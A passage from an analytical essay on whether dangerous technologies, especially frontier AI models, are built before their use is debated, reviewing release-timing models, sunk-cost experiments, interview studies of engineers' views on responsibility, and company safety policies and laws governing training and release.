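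Control becomes harder partly because people and institutions adjust their behavior to a technology once they have it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in keeping the technology then form and obstruct later controls. In the learning example, knowledge increases over time, but so does *q*. Building first is worthwhile only if the knowledge comes before refusal has become too unlikely.

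Building a technology first can inform the later decision about using it only if the knowledge arrives in time, which depends on what people need to know. A test explosion shows at once whether a bomb works, and a few weeks of testing may show whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon. Effects on employment or on relations between countries may appear only after many people are using the technology. For this reason, OpenAI has argued for learning through gradual release, but knowledge gained from use comes too late to inform the decision to start using the model.

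Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preventing any one technology from becoming entrenched. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialized and expensive infrastructure. By that standard, a very large training run is a poor way to keep options open.

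He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even if they knew little about the new technology itself. This weakens the early half of the dilemma. A company about to train a model can look back at how hard it was to withhold its earlier ones.

### Models that begin with a finished AI model

Two formal models of AI release from 2026 start after the company has built its AI model, so they can help a company that already has an AI model but can't be used to judge whether it should have trained one.

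Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study a lab whose new model can help both people who attack software and people who defend it. The lab can release the model to everyone, give defenders early access, or withhold it from both sides. The defenders have more to do. They must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. (Attackers can also work backwards from a patch once it ships.)

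In this setting, giving defenders early access is usually best. For the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its stronger Mythos Preview, the best head start is about 168 days. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation with different plausible values for the models' abilities, and early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases for each of the four steps between models they examined. They got those values from a language model playing five security experts, and they chose how heavily to weigh delay themselves, so the finding that early access is best is better supported than the number of days.

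Another of their results is relevant to the decision to train, although they do not use it that way. When attackers and defenders always have the same model, moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview improves the defenders' score only from −13.79 to −13.22, where 0 would mean no damage and no costs. The frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If a lab knew it would have to release a stronger model to everyone at once, software security alone would give it little reason to train one. It might have other good reasons, such as medical research, which the calculation leaves out.

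Attackers in this model get the new AI model only when the lab makes it public, which assumes that refusal works for as long as the lab wants. At Commey's baseline rate, well-resourced attackers would have a 35 percent chance of getting a substitute within those 168 days.

Commey's own model starts with a lab that "already has a dual-use model", which people can use for good or harm. He compares four policies, and the highest scores in his baseline are close together.

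| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Early access for chosen defenders, then open release after 1.72 years | −1.07 |
| Immediate release of the weights with safeguards | −1.11 |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 |
| Immediate release of the weights with few restrictions | −1.96 |

Commey gives every option a negative score but does not score a world without the model, so the scores do not show that the lab should never have built it. The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of values, releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent and controlled access in 18 percent. Controlled access was best in 8 percent with a narrower range of values and in 32 percent with a wider one.

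Commey's most useful result for the build-first norm is that withholding a finished model can give well-resourced attackers an advantage, if they can find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders can. He adds that release may still be worse, since it also helps less capable attackers and nobody can reverse it. A lab that builds a model before deliberating may therefore be left with no safe choice.

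The nearest exception Commey mentions is a model by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, in which developers make the decision about openness earlier, while they are still competing to build.

### A model in which the speed of building is a choice

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how fast to develop AI far more capable than people and how long to wait before launching it. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause, often for a few months or a few years.

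The reason is a version of the argument from learning. Until the system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. After that, they can study the system itself and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He assumes that progress is very fast for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and slower after that. It can then be worth giving up some of the slower, earlier work to reach the windfall sooner.

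These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that success would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. On those figures alone, launching at once is better than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97 percent. Anyone who also values future generations will want the risk to be much lower. The gain is plausible, but he assumes its size and timing.

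He also places the main risk of catastrophe at the launch. He counts the dangers of a system that has been built but not launched only as a higher death rate in the world at large, which makes the best pause shorter. This leaves out much of what could go wrong if staff used the system internally or somebody stole it during the pause.

In another version, researchers test the system as they make it safer, and the decision-maker launches early if it passes and waits if it fails. Bostrom notes that such tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which is the same condition that *q* represents. He also lists ways a pause could fail, such as work moving to less careful countries or continuing under a national security exemption. If people hurry towards a capability because they expect to pause, but then cannot, they have given up the earlier safety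 work and gained little of the windfall.

Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A LessWrong reader, commenting on *optimal timing for superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom compares humanity to a patient facing risky surgery but lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate, whatever the patient wants. Bostrom accepts that nobody has full control over the timing and says his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. But his advice to build quickly and then wait requires somebody with enough control to enforce the wait.

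### Experiments on money already spent

Everyone in these examples so far has ignored sunk costs, as economists say they should, but psychologists have found that many people do not. If people want to use something because they have paid for it, *q* will be higher than the incentives alone would suggest.

In the best-known experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline. In one version, the airline had completed 90 percent of a project to develop a plane invisible to radar when another firm began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. In other versions, the rival plane already existed when an employee suggested starting the project. Arkes and Blumer also tried wordings in which the airline belonged to somebody else.

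| Situation | Still to pay | What the money buys | Would invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your project, 90% complete | $1 million | The rest of a $10 million project | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Your project, not started | $1 million | A whole $1 million project | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Your project, not started | $10 million | A whole $10 million project | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company's project, 90% complete | $1 million | The rest of a $10 million project | 37 of 58 (64%) |
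| Another company's project, not started | $1 million | A whole $1 million project | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Arkes and Blumer attribute the difference between 85 and 17 percent to sunk cost. They added the $10 million version in case people had turned down the $1 million plane because they expected it to be shoddy. But only the nearly complete project offered a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Some of the students may have chosen to finish it because it was a bargain, as rational people do in the example with a building cost of 60. A cleaner test would offer people a nearly finished plane that had cost them nothing.

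Students who imagined having already invested also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those who imagined starting from nothing. This comparison has the same weakness, because a $10 million plane may really be more likely to succeed than a $1 million one. If investing does cause the optimism, builders who take part in the later debate may overestimate the benefits of what they built.

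Arkes and Blumer measured real behavior in a field experiment at a university theater. They randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. All the buyers received the same tickets. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The effect faded after about six months, with no significant difference in the second half of the season. The sample was also small, at 54 people.

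Another of their questions looks like weaker evidence. Students imagined that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, and 33 of 61 chose the trip that cost $100 over one that cost $50 and promised more enjoyment. But when other students imagined winning a free choice between the same trips, 44 of 86 chose the more expensive one. Many of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip. The finding that economics courses do not reduce the effect is based on the same question, so it is doubtful too.

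Researchers have also studied escalating commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, which Arkes and Blumer describe, business students who felt responsible for an unsuccessful investment put more money into it than students whose earlier choice had succeeded. Such persistence is not always foolish. Northcraft and Wolf argued in 1984 that in many escalation experiments, continuing improves the chance of a reward, just as waiting longer for a bus does.

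### When continuing would do harm

Decisions about dangerous technology are moral as well as financial. Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019), in *Wronging past rights*, tested whether past investment affects moral judgment too. They asked people to imagine developing a drug when a competitor already had a better one. Finishing their own drug meant experimenting on 100 laboratory monkeys and killing them. Some read that 900 monkeys had already died for the project, and others read that none had. A second story involved confiscating and bulldozing houses for an unnecessary highway.

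People were more willing to continue when the project had already killed many monkeys or destroyed many homes. The differences were 0.68 and 0.83 standard deviations, fairly large for experiments of this kind. Past investment had less effect in harmless versions of the stories, which replaced the monkeys with pine trees and the homes with government land, though the contrast was statistically clear only for the highway. In a further experiment, people judged the harmful act about a third of a standard deviation more morally acceptable after earlier investment.

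This evidence fits the build-first norm better than the aircraft question does, because the remaining harm was the same in both conditions and finishing had no obvious benefit. It suggests that building can change what people think is right, as well as what is rational for them to do. Meyers and colleagues registered their plans in advance and analyzed answers from 1,592 people, but they excluded another 832, roughly a third of all participants, who failed questions about the stories.

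*Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect*, by contrast, reports that people in its scenarios were less influenced by past investment when continuing would be dishonest and unfair, and that those who cared more about being moral were less likely to continue. Perhaps past investment sways people more when the wrong resembles accepted practice, as experiments on animals do, than when it is obvious. Most decisions about using a new technology probably resemble the animal experiments, since they involve a possible harm that people can weigh against a benefit.

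Giving the decision to someone else may not remove the effect. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* argues from four experiments with 1,481 participants that people also respond to sunk costs that others have incurred. A government deciding how to use what its scientists have built could therefore be somewhat influenced by the effort already spent, even if its members had no part in the work. The wording of the choice may help a little. Meyers and colleagues cite a finding that more people end a failing project when ending it is presented as taking action.

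It is unclear how strongly any of this affects real decisions. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the sunk cost effect as well documented in surveys, but calls the evidence from behavior "limited and inconsistent". Arkes and Blumer gave their questionnaires to students in Ohio and Oregon, and Meyers and colleagues recruited Americans online. None of these people risked their own money, career or reputation on their answers. They also decided alone, whereas a committee may include someone who never liked the project and is glad to end it.

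The aircraft, drug and highway projects in these experiments were also failing or pointless, whereas the build-first norm is about projects that have succeeded technically. The makers of a working bomb or AI model have no failure to explain away, which might make it easier for them to hold back, but pride in the result might make it harder.

Researchers could test the effect of building first by asking two groups whether to use a finished, dangerous capability. They would tell one group that it had cost a fortune to build and the other that it had cost almost nothing. A third group would set the conditions for its use before anyone built it. All three would get the same facts about benefits and harms, and the cost of using the capability would be the same for each. Any difference between their answers would then come from the history of the project, and not from people rationally ignoring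 the cost of building once it has been spent.

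## What engineers and AI researchers say about responsibility for use

The sunk-cost experiments asked volunteers to imagine building something. Other researchers have asked people who do build things, mostly software engineers and AI specialists, who should answer for the way others use their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. This kind of evidence is good for learning which reasons people give, but much worse for learning how common a reason is or whether it guided what anyone did.

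### Responsibility in a chain of modules

Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that one person can write without knowing how the other parts work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who built AI at companies, at universities and in open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and alter. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was a job for somebody outside their team.

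They pictured their industry as a supply chain, with general methods and tools at the top and products for particular customers at the bottom. They thought control over harm increases towards the bottom, because each step narrows the possible uses. Yet people near the bottom also passed responsibility to someone else. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to defense clients said he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", since program managers handled the customers.

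Widder and Nafus think modularity encourages this attitude, because good programming practice teaches people to ignore whatever lies outside their module. That is plausible, but their interviews cannot separate the effect of modularity from the effects of an ordinary division of labor or the pursuit of profit. Edward Teller said in 1945 that he should have no say over how the bomb was used, before modular programming existed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the interviews, four years after they appeared, for the point that people take responsibility only for the components they control.

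A newer survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), covers software in general. Its respondents were 217 software practitioners recruited through a paid survey site. Only about a third said it was always clear how their code would affect users, although for some of the others it was clear most of the time. Engineers who do not know how their code will affect people can hardly assess its use before writing it.

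*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 outside experts to rate how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks from AI, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly every risk, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5, while users were rated at most moderately responsible. The experts put the most responsibility near the top of the chain, where Widder and Nafus found that people felt it least. But the two groups may have had different things in mind, since the experts were rating the makers of large general-purpose models, and many of Widder and Nafus's engineers made smaller components such as software libraries and performance tests.

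### "The tool is general"

An academic who had found a new way to optimize machine-learning models told Widder and Nafus that its applications were "potentially endless". When asked about worrying uses, he could think only of the general ways people can abuse machine learning. One participant compared his work to making machines that make pipe. If a buyer used the machines to make gun barrels, he said, he did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

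Of the reasons given in these studies, the claim that a tool has no particular use yet comes closest to the build-first norm, because it seems to leave nothing to debate until somebody finds a use. The interviews also show a weakness in this claim, since people can often name a use when asked. A participant who worked on a "general purpose" AI framework said friends had accused him of helping to kill people with drones. He wondered how much he was involved, but admitted, "You can't say it's not true because it is true."

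Open-source developers also give a reason of principle. In another study from 2022, Widder, Nafus and two colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, fabricated videos that can put one person's face on another's body. The contributors appealed to the freedom to run a program for any purpose, a founding idea of the free-software movement, and many saw the technology as neutral. But people were already known to be using it to make pornography of others without their consent. Widder and Nafus point out in their later study that making such software fairer or more transparent does not remedy that harm.

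Some open-source developers also say that they cannot control what people do with their code. This is largely true after publication, but they gave up that control by publishing without restrictions. Widder (2022), in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, suggests building in technical limits that make harmful use harder, even if a skilled user can get around them. A developer has to think of such limits before releasing the code.

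### "The customer decides" and "the law decides"

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. All of them considered ethics critical to their work, but they spread the responsibility among lawmakers, employers, clients, users and even the machines, and kept a limited share for themselves.

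A private-company participant said they would not break the law for clients, "but ultimately, it's up to the client". A public-sector participant said organizations first ask whether something is legal, and called the further question of ethics "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed said similar things. One who built machine translation demonstrations placed "the final responsibility" with the client that would deploy the service, and expected the client's engineers to know about bias.

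An older industry study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found developers who were committed to preventing harm but placed the main responsibility on users. But a developer of healthcare AI felt directly responsible for the well-being of some of the system's users. This fits the supply-chain account, in which people feel more responsible when they can see whom they might hurt.

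Engineers who defer to customers or the law leave some of the moral judgment to others, but they do not necessarily build first and deliberate afterwards, since a client has usually decided what a system is for before ordering it. An engineer who checks that a project is legal before starting it has also considered its use first, though only narrowly.

As Thomas Douglas argued about scientists, such a division works only if the other party does its part. Orr and Davis found reasons to doubt that it does. Clients had the power to set goals but often did not understand the systems. The practitioners did, but they thought the goals were not theirs to choose. One practitioner said that accountability never came up with clients because "they don't understand what they don't understand". Another described data scientists who are told to maximize profits or clicks and given no moral guidance. A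 third called their company "highly, highly ethical" but could not remember what the letters in its motto stood for.

Orr and Davis did not interview any clients, who might have described the arrangement differently. Not all the practitioners were looking for excuses. Several worried about effects they could not foresee, and one said that people in their position often make trade-offs naively, without understanding how those choices affect others.

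### "Someone else would build it"

The deepfake developers also regarded their technology as inevitable. *No One to Blame* (2026) classifies the ways accountability for AI disappears, and one of them is presenting AI as inevitable or beyond meaningful human control.

Researchers at Stanford University who want money from a large AI grant program must first describe their project's risks to society. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe a team that proposed to analyze images of the Earth for environmental purposes. The team recognized that authoritarian governments might use its models for mass surveillance, but argued that the project would add little risk because those governments could already collect the data to train such models. Reviewers pointed out that this assumed the governments would find other data and models more attractive than the team's.

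This team made the replacement argument before starting work, as part of assessing how its work might be used. So people who call a technology inevitable may have deliberated first and concluded that holding back would achieve little. In the deepfake project, the same belief discouraged deliberation because it influenced what contributors thought they could do about harmful use.

### "I lack the power to object"

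Some engineers object to a use, or would like to, but think they cannot change it. In *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees described their own ethical concerns. Insecure jobs and their organizations' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often failed to resolve a concern. The sample probably leans towards worried people. Widder's 2022 article on harmful uses of AI ended by inviting readers to take a survey about ethics concerns, and anyone who reached the end was likely to have some.

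Olson and colleagues surveyed a broader group and found less powerlessness. Of the 181 people who answered the question, 68 (38 percent) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The researchers also asked those who saw ethical issues in their employer's software what they could do.

| Among people who saw ethical issues | Share |
|---|---|
| Could rarely or never intervene | 25% |
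| Rarely or never gave their view to senior colleagues | 19% |
| Said that giving their view rarely or never influenced the product | 27% |

Most respondents therefore had at least some influence. But "ethical issues" in this survey included poor access for disabled users and careless handling of data. Getting a team to fix an interface that blind people cannot use is much easier than persuading a company to abandon a product.

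*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a survey of software developers in Silicon Valley. Most recognized that their products could affect civil liberties and political debate, but they often faced ethical dilemmas and pressure from superiors. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives figures from what appears to be the same survey. Of 421 developers questioned in 2024, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 percent said they would implement a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security feature that surveils citizens.

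The regret is consistent with building first and deliberating afterwards, since these people judged the project unfavorably after working on it. But some may have foreseen the harm and gone ahead because they needed the job. The 74 percent is even harder to interpret, because developers with different reasons would write the same code. It could include some who think use is none of their business, others who are afraid to refuse, and others who believe that security justifies some surveillance.

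What people say about their power also depends on the job market. In 2022 Widder told engineers that they could leave an employer over ethics with "only a small if any gap in employment or pay cut". In February 2026 Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that people feared they might not find another job. An engineer could have objected in 2022 and kept quiet in 2026 without changing their moral views.

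People who lack the power to refuse a project sometimes stall it instead. Widder and Nafus interviewed a woman whose team was asked by a client to track the movements of garment workers, which the client called "object tracking". She watched the videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the system would report them for taking a break. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away. They had assessed the use and stopped the work before completing it, but they had not felt able to refuse openly.

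Another participant learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had canceled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. Someone else wanted the company to say where customers used the software and for what purpose. They wanted to know more about how their work was used, and to have more say in it, than their employers allowed, but neither asked for a veto.

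### Which reasons put building first

| Reason | Does it put building before debate? | Who is left to decide about use |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is general | Yes, because there seems to be no particular use to discuss yet | Whoever adapts the tool |
| The customer decides | Not necessarily, since a customer often chooses the use before ordering | The customer |
| The law decides | Not necessarily, since a law can rule out a use before work starts | Lawmakers and courts |
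| Someone else would build it | Sometimes, if it makes debate seem pointless | Often nobody in particular |
| I lack the power to object | No, and the speaker may want an earlier debate | The employer |

Only the generality of the tool clearly supports building first and deliberating afterwards, and this reason applies better to general-purpose AI than to most software. The reasons based on customers and the law support handing over decisions about use, whether those decisions are made before or after the tool is built. Powerlessness does not support either practice, but it explains why somebody might follow a norm they reject.

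Some engineers may follow the norm without a reason, because they never notice that they are making an ethical choice. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but were often unaware of the ethical decisions in their work. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues from earlier studies that AI developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a community to discuss their choices with.

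### Do AI researchers want to wait?

Few surveys ask directly about timing. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did so for AI that might have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. About 260 AI researchers rated several statements on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers meaning agreement.

| What AI developers should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Implement safeguards now | 0.79 |
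| Implement safeguards once such systems exist or soon will | 0.16 |
| Never implement safeguards | −1.17 |
| Never build such systems | −0.70 |

These researchers preferred acting early to waiting, which is evidence that they don't think building first and deliberating afterwards is right. But on average they also disagreed with never building such systems, and disagreed more strongly with a government ban (−0.91). They seem to have wanted precautions before the capability exists while leaving open whether to build it. The comparison between acting early and waiting is slightly unclear because "soon will" also describes a time before anyone has succeeded. The questions were also about what developers in general should do, and a researcher can recommend safeguards for a system somebody else may build without giving anything up.

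Companies appear to have begun asking some questions earlier. Deng and colleagues found that the older studies often described teams that neglected fairness, meaning whether a system treats different groups equally, when they first designed a feature, and reacted after outsiders reported a bias. In studies from 2024 and 2025, many teams considered biased data and effects on disadvantaged groups while still defining the problem.

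Most of this comparison is between different people at different companies. One study in the review is stronger because it is based on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But companies have issued many AI ethics policies in that time, so some of the change may be in what employees have learned to say.

A team can test a system for bias from the first day and still leave the decision about its use until the end. A researcher who worked on military AI told Widder and Nafus that he wanted more discussion of bias in cyber weapons. He was less concerned about how his customers chose whom to target.

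### What research papers leave out

Published papers provide evidence that does not depend on what people tell an interviewer. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 15 percent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible negative effects.

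Researchers could therefore succeed in the field without discussing use in print. They may still have thought about it, because authors write what reviewers reward and have limited space. An academic told Widder and Nafus that nobody at a conference asks what ethical steps you took, and that "they just want to see your result". The 100 papers were also unusually influential, so less prominent work may differ.

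In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analyzed a sample of these statements and found that they varied in how specific and how certain they were about consequences. The requirement got researchers to write about use, but only after they had finished the research, at about the stage when biologists began to argue over the altered H5N1 viruses. By then, the AI researchers had already chosen their data, models and evaluation methods. Bernstein and colleagues make this objection to conference requirements in general.

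Writing a statement at the end could still influence an author's next project by changing how they think. Readers can't tell from the statements whether that happened.

### When the questions came earlier

In the mid-2000s Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, spent long periods in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He regularly asked researchers there about decisions they were making, including what they were considering, what alternatives they had and what might follow from each. Fisher called the approach "midstream modulation" because it takes place after the research has been funded and before the results reach users.

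Fisher reported that social considerations already influenced the researchers' technical choices without their noticing, and that the conversations led them to deliberately change some of their practices. Other social scientists and humanists later repeated the exercise in laboratories in several countries. An observer in the laboratory can see changes that a survey would miss. But Fisher was assessing the effect of his own questions, in a laboratory that had agreed to host him. The researchers were also adjusting projects they had already decided to pursue.

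Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place even earlier, before researchers receive funding. They submit a short statement of their project's risks to society and what they will do about them. The grant program chooses the proposals it would like to fund, a panel from several disciplines comments on them, and the program releases the money only after the panel has finished.

In the first year the panel considered six proposals for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns. For 26 of the small projects, panelists raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers from 23 of the small projects later answered a survey, and 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project, including 67 percent of those the panel had asked to respond.

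Interviews with 16 of the researchers give a more modest picture.

| Effect on the project | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Could name a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected an influence | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| The review could have led to a change, but came too late | 1 |

Two of the four described significant changes. One was an engineer developing technology to improve well-being in buildings, who considered making privacy the leading research question. Among the large projects, a team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether schools might use the system to replace teachers. Such a commitment is easy to make before anyone has built the tutor but could be difficult afterwards.

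These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that early questions cause better decisions. Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, had no comparison group and did not measure what researchers thought or did before it. A third of the small projects did not answer the survey. A few researchers had applied to the program because of the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics. The figures also reflect only what people said about their plans, and nobody checked the finished projects. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of experience to recommend ethical reflection for federal grants. The review was still running then, but its long use does not show what effect it had.

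The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals. It could recommend against funding but regarded that as a last resort, and the grant program kept the final decision. The first year therefore shows that early questions can change how people carry out a project, but it provides little evidence on whether those questions would lead people to stop one. The clearest evidence on timing comes from the researcher whose review came too late, because the panel's concerns were about data collection and the researcher had already collected the data.

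## What company policies and laws require before training and before release

The Stanford researchers had to describe a project's risks before they received any money, but AI companies have to answer few questions that early. Under the policies and laws that applied in December 2026, the strictest checks come before release, and weaker ones cover use inside the company. A company planning a large training run may have to notify the European Commission, but none of these rules requires it to wait for a public body's permission.

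### Notice, assessment and permission

A duty to notify requires a company to tell somebody what it is doing, and a duty to assess requires it to work out the risks and perhaps publish its findings. Neither stops a project unless somebody also has the power to forbid it. A homeowner who wants to build an extension, for example, may have to tell the neighbors, hire an engineer to check the plans, and get a permit. The neighbors or the engineer may persuade the owner to reconsider, but only the permit office can forbid the work.

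Companies write some of the rules themselves in safety frameworks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, METR introduced the idea in 2023 and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was preparing another version.

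The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. In the United States, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements.

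| Document | Before a training run | During training | Before internal deployment | Before release | Who decides | Can it produce a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A promise to delay in two scenarios | A report on risks every 3–6 months | No fixed deadline; an analysis of a much riskier model can follow its first use | A published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Yes, by the company |
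| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Nothing for a run as such | Safeguards once a model reaches the "Critical" level | Tests of agents that are a large advance | Safeguards if the model reaches the "High" level | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Yes, by the company |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Nothing for a run as such | Tests for critical capability levels | A safety case for some large deployments | A safety case | An internal governance body | Yes, by the company |
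| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice, once the company knows the model will cross the threshold | Risk assessment, with lighter tests at chosen points | Under the code, a judgment that the risks are acceptable | A full evaluation and a report to the EU's AI Office | The company, then the European Commission | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing for a run as such | Nothing specific | A published policy for reviewing risks before extensive internal use | A public report on the model | The company; the attorney general can seek fines | Not by the state |
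| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | The company; the attorney general can seek fines | Not by the state |
| White House accord | Nothing for a run as such | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | No separate rule | No separate rule, but monitoring and audits apply | The company, under a board committee | Only by the company |

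### What has to happen before release

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Such a model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

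Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a documented argument that a model's risks are acceptable. An internal governance body must approve it before broad deployment, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A newsletter's analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but its governance section as thin, because the framework still relies on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

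Anthropic's current policy relies more on the company publishing its reasoning than on a fixed test. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" about development and deployment plans.

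These decision-makers also depend on the company's success, so Anthropic has added some checks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report if the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. Outside experts must review a report that covers a very capable model and leaves out important information, and the trust can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers can criticize the company publicly but cannot overrule it. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

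The laws also put much of the work just before release. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. The report must include the model's intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not let state officials keep a model off the market because they find the report alarming. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company publishes nothing, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, but that is less than one percent of the cost of developing a leading system.

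California may also find it harder to enforce a promise under SB 53 if it appears only in a company's voluntary policy and not in its legal framework. Anthropic states that it handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and Europe, while its Preparedness Framework contains commitments that can go beyond those duties.

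New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version dropped the prohibition and follows California's law closely, though it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger. The earlier wording would have let a court consider whether a company should have released its model, while under the final version the main question is whether the company published and followed its own rules.

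If the European Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model, and back these requests with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a recall is of little use once people have downloaded the weights.

The US government also tests models at about the same stage. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security risks before the models reached the market. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) describes a later voluntary arrangement under which companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. A month may be enough to find an ability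 that worries officials, but by then the company has paid for the training and probably made plans to sell the model.

### What has to happen before staff use a model

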